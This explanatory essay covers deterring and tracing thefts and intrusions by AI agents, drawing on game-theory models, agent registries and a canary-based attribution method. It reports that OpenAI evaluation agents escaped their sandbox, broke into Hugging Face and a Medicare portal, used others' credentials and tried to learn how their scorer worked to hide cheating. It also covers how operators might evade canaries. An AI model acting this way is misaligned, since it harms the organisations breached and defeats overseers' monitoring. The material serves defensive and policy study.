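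| | Decides afterwards | Commits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack, given an opportunity | 1 | 1/2 |
| Chance of retaliation after the ambiguous signal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance of retaliation after the strong signal | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Defender's average loss | 0.425 | 0.256 |

A defender that decides afterwards wastes half its effort. The ambiguous signal is just as likely without an attack, so retaliating after it doesn't increase the attacker's risk. Only retaliation after the strong signal increases that risk, by (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6, which is too little to deter an attack even when the benefit is the smaller one, 1/4.

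If the defender commits to retaliating three quarters of the time after the strong signal, the added risk rises to exactly 1/4, and the attacker holds back unless its benefit is 1. With fewer attacks, the ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, so the defender does best to ignore it. But to keep the commitment, the defender must retaliate half the time after the strong signal even when its gain is only 1/5 and it expects to lose by retaliating.

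In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky turn this into advice for the United States. They argue that it should retaliate harder than it otherwise would when an attack is clearly attributable, and hold back when it is not. They oppose holding governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory, because location is weak evidence. They also disagree with the Pentagon's 2018 decision to concentrate on China and Russia. They would direct the extra threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they respond strongly to the risk of retaliation. Deterring those adversaries makes attacks by the others easier to attribute, because there are fewer other suspects.

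A defender may also benefit from ruling out mild responses. In the 2020 model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options never leads to more attacks, but adding a weaker one can. A defender unsure who attacked is tempted to use the weaker weapon because a mistake would be less serious, and attackers foresee the lighter punishment. Schelling's point that milder threats can be more believable doesn't apply here, because the defender is assumed to gain by punishing a culprit it is sure of. The model also omits some drawbacks of drastic weapons, such as making their use seem normal.

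### Claims about the power to retaliate

An attacker may also be unsure how much damage the defender can do in return. If the defender demonstrated a hacking tool, the attacker could fix the flaw it relies on, so the defender can only make claims that nobody can check. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) examines whether such claims can still deter.

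In their model, one attacker faces a defender whose ability to retaliate is either high or low. The defender claims to have high or low ability, the attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender then sees imperfect evidence of an attack. The defender's claims can't always be truthful, because the attacker would believe them and a defender could then gain by lying. But they can still carry some information, for example if a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes does.

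*Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, an earlier version by Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), gives two numerical cases. In one, the chance of an attack is 77.2 per cent in an equilibrium where the attacker ignores claims, and 71.5 per cent when claims are informative. Informative claims also reduce the defender's average loss from 0.36 to 0.298, where the loss from an attack is set at 1.

In the other case, attacks rise from 26 to 72.9 per cent, yet the defender's average loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249. The researchers call this "anti-deterrence". The defender is less likely to retaliate by mistake when attacks are more common, and the additional attacks come mostly when the defender is strong and gains most from retaliating.

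These results only weakly support boasting. In the first case, the formulas imply that the attacker attacks about 87 per cent of the time after the defender claims to be strong and only 41 per cent after it admits to being weak. These odd rates keep the defender willing to play its part in the equilibrium, but a real attacker may not behave that way. Both cases also have more than one equilibrium, and the model doesn't show how the two sides would reach the one with informative claims.

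### When to accuse anyone

A victim can also choose to say nothing. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria didn't immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains such restraint with a model of one attacker and one victim. An accusation hurts an attacker that is vulnerable to blame, perhaps because it depends on its reputation or fears a counterattack, but accusing an invulnerable attacker only makes the victim look weak.

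A victim that doesn't know which kind it faces has to weigh the options. It gains g by blaming a vulnerable attacker and loses C by blaming an invulnerable one. Saying nothing costs it n, for example in public criticism. If v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, the victim should blame it when

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

Suppose the victim gains g = 4 by accusing a vulnerable attacker, loses C = 10 by accusing one that is not vulnerable, and loses n = 1 by staying silent. The victim should make the accusation only if it is more than 64 per cent sure that the attacker is vulnerable. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 6, the threshold drops to 29 per cent, although the victim has learned nothing new about the attacker.

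In this model, an invulnerable attacker has nothing to fear from being identified, so better attribution doesn't deter it. This fits the North Korean hackers in the earlier cases, whom the FBI named within days. A vulnerable attacker may hold back if it thinks the victim probably knows enough for its blame to do harm. Peace between two parties that could each attack the other therefore requires both to be vulnerable.

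Even then, a third party can start a conflict by attacking one of them in a way that implicates the other. An accident can have the same effect. Edwards and colleagues also find that it is dangerous for one side to be worse at attributing attacks. That side can expect to be attacked often, and it may attack first because it has little to lose.

### Repeated attacks and reluctant defenders

The 2020 model covers a single opportunity to attack. A defender that faces the same raider repeatedly can combine the evidence. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 agents, and each theft leaves a list of 100 suspects: the thief and 99 others chosen at random. After two thefts by the same agent, about one innocent agent on average appears on both lists. After three, the chance that any innocent agent appears on all the lists is about 1 per cent. Repeated theft can therefore remove much of the protection that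 a crowd gives, provided the thief keeps the same name and the victims share their lists.

The model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* also fixes each party's role as either attacker or defender. If parties could switch roles, retaliating against the wrong one might spread the conflict, because the innocent party could strike back. The conflict might also end there if the innocent party couldn't tell who had hit it. The paper raises both possibilities but doesn't model them.

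The model also omits the defender's reluctance to fight. In the model, victims fail to retaliate only because they doubt who is guilty, but real victims may know the culprit and still back down because fighting would leave them worse off. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender whose willingness to fight is unknown to its opponent. The defender can try to prove its resolve by doing something expensive, such as holding a military exercise. Normally the exercise has to cost so much that an irresolute defender wouldn't copy it.

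One proposal is for the defender to commit, before it knows how much it will care about a particular dispute, to a rule that links its later resolve to visible actions. It can still choose whether to fight or back down. Because the rule fixes what each action means, the defender can use the cheapest action that others can distinguish. The rule can also reverse the usual meaning of a costly action. A defender that is likely to be resolute saves money by taking that action only when it is irresolute, so that doing nothing indicates resolve.

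Publicly staking its reputation on a threat serves the defender better than the rule does if backing down would be embarrassing enough. If the embarrassment would be mild, an irresolute defender may bluff, and opponents sometimes test the threat and end up fighting a resolute defender. The rule then gives the defender a better outcome and makes war less likely. But Sawada and colleagues assume that the defender knows who is challenging it, so they leave out the attribution problem.

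The 2020 model also assumes a fixed number of possible attackers. But an agent that can open new accounts can increase the number of suspects, and the defender may punish one of those accounts without harming the agent.

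## What can be punished when an agent can change its name?

An agent is anonymous if nobody can connect what it does today with what it did yesterday. It has a pseudonym if it keeps one name or key, so that others can look up its record without knowing who runs it. This allows some punishment, because others can refuse to deal with an agent whose name is linked to theft. In 2008 Ford and Strauss argued that accountability usually fails online because people can discard their identities, and that anonymity itself does less harm. When an email service bans a spammer, for example, the spammer opens another account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents as lacking "identity friction". An agent under sanctions may be able to copy itself and obtain new credentials, while people can't easily change their fingerprints or their friends.

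### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens to a community when new names are free. In the model, random pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma each round. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up the full record of any name.

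If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who can change names freely can cheat and then avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one typing error would end cooperation for everyone.

In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players who cheat them part of the time. If players stay for ten rounds on average in a large community with few mistakes, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. This lowers a newcomer's expected earnings in its first round by about 1.05. An established player that cheats a fair partner gains 1 at once. If it then returns under a new name, it has to pay dues again and can't collect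 them from others, which lowers its expected earnings by 1 and cancels the gain.

Honest newcomers bear the same losses as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart. Established players receive about half of what newcomers lose, and the other half is wasted. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does much better in a large community where players occasionally make mistakes. The waste is about half a unit per player, however long the player stays, so the burden would be heaviest for short-lived agents. It equals 14 per cent of what a player could earn in four rounds, 5 per cent over ten rounds and 0.5 per cent over 100.

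Online traders have imposed dues on newcomers in many ways. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and when strangers traded *Magic* cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first.

An entry fee avoids the waste, since someone else can use the money, but a fee high enough to stop rich players from cheating may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" names. An intermediary would check each person's identity and certify one pseudonym for them, using a cryptographic signature that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. Ford and Strauss suggested handing out such names at in-person gatherings. For AI agents, either scheme would have to issue one name per operator, because an operator can create as many agents as it likes.

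### The largest theft that a lost name can deter

Suppose it costs a thief c to replace its name, and there is a chance q that others catch the theft and stop dealing with the old name. If the thief has nothing else to lose, punishment through reputation deters a theft worth G only when

G ≤ q × c

The thief can replace its old name with one of equal value at a cost of c, which includes any registration fee and the income it loses while the new name builds up a record. The old name may have been worth much more than c.

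For example, suppose an established agent earns 10 a day, while a new name costs 2 to register and earns only 1 a day for the first 30 days. Then c is 2 + 30 × 9 = 272. If q is 0.5, the threat deters thefts of up to 136. To deter a theft of 1,000, the community would have to raise c to 2,000, which it could do by keeping all newcomers, including honest ones, on 1 a day for 222 days.

A thief can also register spare names in advance. If a name becomes trusted just by being 30 days old, the spares can all age together. The thief then loses only 2 each time it replaces a name, and the threat deters only thefts of 1 or less. Dues are harder to avoid this way if they require real dealings with established members.

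A good reputation can even make theft more tempting. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) modelled an agent whose record attracts business. A better and longer record gives the agent more to lose, but customers also trust it with more money. In the example above, the agent would not steal 100 from its customers. If its record improved until customers trusted it with 500, and a replacement name still cost 272, stealing would be profitable. Gatta and colleagues also found that a deposit can discourage theft but makes honest business more expensive.

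### Posing as many agents at once

Anyone who can easily get new names can also use many at once. Douceur called this a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which concerns networks that spread a job over many computers for protection, for example by storing several copies of a file. If one party poses as many computers, it may end up holding every copy. Douceur showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify names, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all parties have equal resources. A network could require every name to solve a puzzle at the same moment, but a party with ten times the usual computing power could still run ten names.

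A thief can use extra names to replace those it has lost, or use some names to vouch for others. Both uses threaten ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May. It counted 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most of the names were placeholders, and only about 12,000 had a valid registration file that listed a service. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agent identities existed in blockchain-based markets by October.

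| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a linked task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

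Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first coins from the same source, directly or through a chain of transfers. This method could also flag unrelated people who bought coins from the same exchange, so the true shares may be lower. The researchers did not establish whether false ratings caused anyone to lose money.

On all three blockchains, one top rating could lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. One rating could also destroy a good record, because the registry accepts enormous numbers and calculates a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. The standard includes a warning against relying on unfiltered averages and leaves better scoring to others. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the systems expected to assess reviewers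 did not yet exist.

The name-cost limit is therefore very low on Base. Even if registering a name there cost ten times as much as posting a rating, a thief could get a new name with a perfect score for about 3 cents. The threat of losing a name could then deter thefts of at most about 3 cents, while the average agent with traceable payments had received $16.74. A thief can also buy an established name, because ERC-8004 names are transferable tokens.

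False bad ratings weaken deterrence too. As in the model of imperfect attribution, punishment deters theft only to the extent that a thief can expect more of it than an honest agent can. If rivals can ruin an agent's record for less than a cent, staying honest gives the agent little protection.

Zhang and colleagues propose a system in which reputation works like a credit limit. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. Suppose honest agents extend a total of 20 units of trust to names that a thief controls. The thief can add thousands of names and assign unlimited trust between them, but honest buyers still never have more than 20 units at risk at once. A bad rating from the buyer permanently uses up the trust behind that payment.

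In tests with up to 10,000 false names, losses stayed within the limit. But the system has to start from a set of trusted agents, and approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21. That would be expensive on Base, where the median agent had received $0.70 in total.

### Punishing a thief without knowing its name

A community can also punish cheating without names or records. In Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), players meet in random pairs, don't know whom they are dealing with and see only their own encounters. Everyone starts by cooperating, but a player that is cheated then cheats all its later partners. Cheating spreads this way until other players cheat the original cheat. Changing its name doesn't protect it, because these players cheat every partner they meet.

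The number of distrustful players roughly doubles each round at first, then grows more slowly once distrustful players start meeting each other. If the doubling continued, distrust would reach 1,000 players in ten rounds and a million in twenty. According to Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, the patience that players need therefore grows slowly with the size of the community.

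Getting victims to pass the distrust on is harder. A player that meets a cheat in the first round knows that hardly anyone else is affected, so it may prefer to keep cooperating and slow the spread. Kandori could rule this out only if cooperating with a cheat brings a very large loss. Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 16* that this loss has to become implausibly large as the community grows.

Glenn Ellison solved the problem in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) by making the punishment milder. After each round, a random public signal may trigger an amnesty. If the chance of amnesty is set correctly, players don't want to start the distrust but do want to spread it once it has begun. Ellison then showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation without the signal.

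Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) went much further in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*. They proved that in a wide range of games, without records or communication, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Even anonymous players can tell some deviations apart. For example, if the plan calls for one particular player to cheat for a while, the others can eventually detect that a second player is cheating too.

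These results depend on nearly everyone following the plan. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) gives each player a small chance of being a type that always cheats. In a large anonymous community, cooperation then collapses, however patient the other players are. If an ordinary player starts cheating all the time, the community appears to have one more player of this type. That hardly changes how others behave, so the player suffers almost no punishment.

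| Result | Group size and patience | Mistakes and constant cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Kandori | Any fixed size with enough patience, if cooperating with a cheat is costly enough | None; one mistake ends cooperation |
| Ellison | Any fixed size with enough patience | Rare, independent mistakes, which must be rarer in larger groups |
| Deb and colleagues | Any fixed size with enough patience | None |
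| Sugaya and Wolitzky | Cooperation fails in large groups at any level of patience | A small share of constant cheats |

Agents that trade many times an hour may meet the patience requirement, since they barely wait for the next round. But an agent that exists for a single task may be gone before the distrust reaches it. Mistakes are a bigger problem, because if 12,000 agents each made one mistake in 1,000 rounds, there would be about 12 mistakes every round, and distrust would almost never die out. An open market will probably also attract some agents whose operators built them to steal. The optimistic results fit a small, closed group of long-lived agents better than a public registry.

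The size of the theft also matters. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, found that as noise and the gain from cheating increase, community enforcement loses value faster than a fixed partnership does. Distrust may therefore discourage an agent from skimping on a cheap job but not from emptying an account.

Names and communication can restore cooperation. Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with its behaviour. Wolitzky reports that in a large group where some players always cheat and each pair seldom meets, recognising one another isn't enough, but players can cooperate if they gossip about everyone else's standing. Agents can gossip with little effort, though a thief with a thousand names can spread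 a thousand false reports.

### Which loss affects the decision to steal?

A penalty can fall on a session, a model, an account or an operator. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an imaginary case to show how hard it can be to choose among them. A homeowner accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other agents, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist.

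A session, meaning a single run of an agent, can lose its remaining time, the chance to finish its task and any money it still controls. The threat of these losses can affect its choice only if it values what it would lose and expects to be punished before it ends. A later session with no memory of the punishment learns nothing from it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, therefore treats sanctions on agents without such memory as containment. Limiting how often an agent can act reduces the damage it does, even if the prospect of being limited doesn't deter it. Disapproval from other agents might influence agents that have learned from human writing, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats this as an open question.

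The company that hosts a model can withdraw or retrain it. Retraining may reform the model and prevent later thefts, even if the model never considered that it might be retrained. Retraining would deter a theft only if the prospect mattered to the model during the session in which it decides whether to steal. One theft among millions of sessions may barely change the chance of retraining. Withdrawing the model would also hurt every honest customer who uses it.

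Punishment can take away an account's or key's balance, record and access to a market. Whoever controls the account or key will consider that loss, but a thief can empty the account before anyone freezes it. The thief then loses only the cost of a replacement name, so the limit of q × c applies again.

The operator usually has much more to lose than the agent, including other money, customers and sometimes its freedom. If the operator orders the theft, it weighs that possible loss when deciding. If the agent steals on its own initiative, the threat of a penalty can only encourage the operator to supervise its agents better. Suppose an agent steals in one task out of 1,000, and the operator has to pay 5,000 for each theft traced to it. If victims trace 40 per cent of thefts, the operator expects to pay 2 per task, so it should spend up to that amount on supervision that prevents the thefts.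 If they trace only 10 per cent, it should spend no more than 0.5.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that penalties for people will be enough, because operators can't watch everything their agents do. They distinguish a "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a person, from a "thick" one, which identifies a lasting unit with coherent goals that can itself respond to penalties. To provide both, they propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and agents would need its digital certificate to act for it. Since agents need resources for almost any goal, the threat of losing those resources should give the agents in charge a reason to obey the law and to check the agents working under them. The argument requires only that agents pursue goals competently, not that they are conscious.

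A court could still take only what the A-corp owned. An owner could keep little money in it and start another after a theft, as some people abandon a company with debts and continue the business through a new one. The proposal would make this harder to hide. Founders would have to disclose the owners and publicly record any change of ownership, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). A thief would still prefer an unregistered key if that key could hold money. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and discuss making A-corps legally mandatory.

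## Can an attack by an AI agent be traced to its operator?

The threat of a penalty can influence an operator only if someone can trace the agent to that operator. Several times in 2026, agents that AI companies were testing entered other organisations' computer systems. In the best-documented cases, the victim learned who was responsible only with help from the AI company's records.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

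In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were inside its main systems from 11 July until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous system of AI agents. By then the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know who ran the agents, or whether they used a hosted model or one on the attacker's own computers.

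Hugging Face's analysis of the attack showed what the agents had done but not who had deployed them. The company eventually recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days, nearly three a minute, according to a summary in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the details came from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face analysed the evidence with AI, which took hours instead of the usual days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work, so it switched to a model it could run itself.

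OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

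| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI agents working on other tasks use Hugging Face users' credentials |
| 8 July | Agents in the cybersecurity evaluation reach the internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
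| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Published accounts differ on when the attack began because they count from different events. OpenAI counts from the agents' access to the internet on 8 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts a day later, with an action on the outside server rather than on its own systems. Dubach, a blogger who compared the accounts, puts the entry into Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. Identification took nine days from that entry. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives roughly ten, citing a Wall Street Journal report.

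Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI before OpenAI called, because it had the name of an OpenAI server. But an attacker can plant a name like that to frame someone else, and only OpenAI could check it against a record of its agents' activity. The matching credentials were much stronger evidence, but they became available only when the companies compared what they had found.

OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff handling another alert traced suspicious activity to an evaluation of the same kind and advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI had records of its agents' behaviour throughout, but did not connect them to the Hugging Face breach until four days after it became public.

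Working out why the agents attacked took longer still. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI then gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face could not have read from its side. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the researchers found the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating from it. About 700 agents took part, all with the same operator.

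### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Those 84 days include the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it took to report it.

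Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the model had opened public and non-public files. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the government did not believe the model had reached any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, adds that the incident may have affected three other government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI.

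Hugging Face detected and stopped its intruders before it learned who had sent them. Services Australia seems to have learned of the intrusion and the culprit at the same time, from OpenAI, so it depended on the vendor for detection as well as attribution.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing. An organisation that noticed such an intrusion might have traced it to a rented server, but would have needed Anthropic's records to link it to a particular test.

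### What outsiders found in public traces

People other than the victim and the vendor also identified agents. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller traced the takeover of two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May to OpenAI's agents. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that the takeover was part of the July attack. OpenAI said that in August it had already disclosed the events of 13 May, and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the additional activity he found. This account comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026). It also says, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's staff did not realise their agents were behind malicious activity on the software platform RubyGems until an outside group found it.

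That group, the Nightingale Collective, also helped investigate about 18,000 posts on a small volunteer-run German wiki. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the agents that wrote the posts identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the wiki to share answers and ways around restrictions. Their internet addresses belonged to cloud companies and to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, so the addresses alone would not have led to OpenAI. The investigators concluded that these agents were probably not the group that attacked Hugging Face.

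A signature in a post is weak evidence when anyone can write one, but it becomes more convincing when thousands of posts contain details of the same tasks and working environment. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructed parts of the July attack entirely from public information. The agents had left much of it behind by communicating through public websites. An agent that moves stolen money in one transaction would leave far less evidence.

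As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI and Anthropic did not want their agents to enter these systems. The incidents are therefore better evidence about attribution than about deterrence, since the threat of retaliation cannot deter an operator from ordering a theft it does not intend. They may also make attribution look easier than it would be against a thief, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within a day of its internal alert, while a criminal with the same logs would have deleted them.

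Identifying the operator does not settle what it should be held responsible for. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control and led to its author's conviction. According to the Chinese report, 15 US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face incident.

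### Connecting the act to the account

In most thefts by AI agents, the operator would probably be a customer of the company that hosts the model. The victim sees what the agent does, and perhaps the internet address it uses. The hosting company sees the text going into and out of its model and knows which account is paying, but it does not see what the agent does elsewhere. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe this split in *Who Owns This Agent?* and propose a way to link the two sets of information.

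They point out that human attackers cause the same problem and that investigators can solve individual cases with platform records, payment trails and court orders. But each case needs a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents could create cases faster than people can investigate them. A willing vendor also needs to know where to look, since it may be running an enormous number of sessions.

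Their method is to put distinctive content, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. An authority that the vendor trusts, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim.

1. The authority plants the content and records when the agent reads it.
2. It sends the vendor a description of the content and a narrow window of time.
3. The vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that match.
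4. The vendor can warn or suspend the account, or identify its holder if the law requires it.

If a fraudulent agent answers messages, for example, the authority can send it one containing an invented reference code. The agent sends the code to its model with the rest of the message, so the code appears in the model vendor's log next to an account number. The vendor does not have to show the authority anyone else's conversations.

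An agent that does not accept messages is harder to reach. The authority has to predict which website, file or person it will go to next and plant the content there. A wrong guess produces no evidence about the agent, but it does not incriminate anyone either.

A random code is easy to find, but an operator can remove it by having another program rewrite all input before it reaches the hosted model. For operators who might do this, Chocron and colleagues replace the code with a combination of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking, or a web page's purpose and layout. Rewording a page usually doesn't change its purpose. The authority picks a few properties at random from a long list and keeps them secret from the operator, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

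The combination is much rarer than any single property, even if each is common. If each of five properties appeared in 10 per cent of ordinary sessions, independently of the others, only about one ordinary session in 2,200 would contain at least four of them.

### How well planted content works

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on simulated conversations, on real web pages and on an agent solving practice hacking problems. When operators did not interfere, exact search recovered every reference code planted in the conversations and in the responses to the hacking agent. Planting codes in web pages was less reliable, because agents often strip or summarise a page before passing it to the model. When another AI model extracted the page's content, codes in the best visible positions still got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

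The table shows the results for combinations of five properties. The vendor required four matches for web pages and hacking sessions, and three for conversations. In the third column, the operator rewords everything without knowing what to look for. In the fourth, it knows the full list of possible properties and tries to replace each one it finds.

| Setting | Found without evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked content wrongly matched |
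|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting worked best in conversations, where each property appears in only one or a few short messages. A web page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, so some sign of it usually survives rewriting.

Even a low rate of false matches can leave the victim with many suspects. Suppose 10,000 sessions are active during the search window and one of them belongs to the thief. At the 1.5 per cent error rate for conversations, about 150 other sessions would match. The thief's session would probably match too, but any one session on the list would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being the thief's.

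Planting new content can shorten the list. If the authority chose a new combination and the errors were independent, only about two of the innocent sessions would match both times. After a third search, the expected number of innocent sessions matching every time would be about 0.03, while the thief's session would match all three times with a probability of about 90 per cent. The errors may not be independent, however, since a long or unusual session could match repeatedly. The method also requires the agent to keep reading what the authority plants, which a thief that strikes once and leaves will not do.

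The vendor can also apply a stricter test. For web pages, requiring all five properties instead of four lowered false matches from 10.6 to 2.0 per cent, but it also lowered the share of marked pages that the vendor found from 96.9 to 86.3 per cent. With nine properties and a threshold of six, the vendor found 79 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched only 0.2 per cent of unmarked ones. At that rate, about 20 of every 10,000 innocent sessions would still be on the list.

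An operator can avoid a match by discarding everything that might be marked, but because it does not know which properties the authority chose, it must also discard a lot of ordinary content. In the strict tests, this meant losing 84 per cent of unmarked conversations, 46 per cent of unmarked web pages and 43 per cent of unmarked hacking sessions. A fraudster who ignored 84 per cent of replies would probably earn noticeably less, but a thief looking for one large target might accept the loss.

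Rewriting also reduced the hacking agent's success rate. In a test with six planted properties, the agent solved 39 per cent of its problems without rewriting and 17 per cent with it. In a separate test with nine properties, rewritten conversations were more than twice as long and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers. These results come from different settings than the detection rates in the table, so they do not show what an operator would have to give up to achieve those rates.

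Some of the results may also be too favourable. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text, and the researchers did not compare samples of equal length. The conversations were synthetic, and the error rate for hacking sessions is based on only 150 unmarked examples.

### Where the method stops working

The method works only if vendors agree to search their logs and do so honestly. If the authority doesn't know which vendor hosts the model, it has to ask all of them. The logs must also still exist. If a vendor kept them for 30 days, a victim that discovered an intrusion after 84 days, as in the Medicare case, would be too late.

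This method does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. Vendors currently offer the most capable models, so a thief who avoids them has to use a weaker one, but it only has to be good enough for the theft. If thieves risked being traced through hosted models, some would switch to running their own, and the method would then mainly identify careless thieves and honest operators.

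A theft may be traceable even if it happens too fast for anyone to compose a message to the agent, as when an agent empties an account in two seconds. Chocron and colleagues point out that any sufficiently long piece of text can act as a marker if it is unique within the search window. A bank could include a new transaction number in every page it serves and search for that number after a theft. This would work only if the number reached the hosted model, and an agent might leave the transfer to an ordinary program that never sends the page there.

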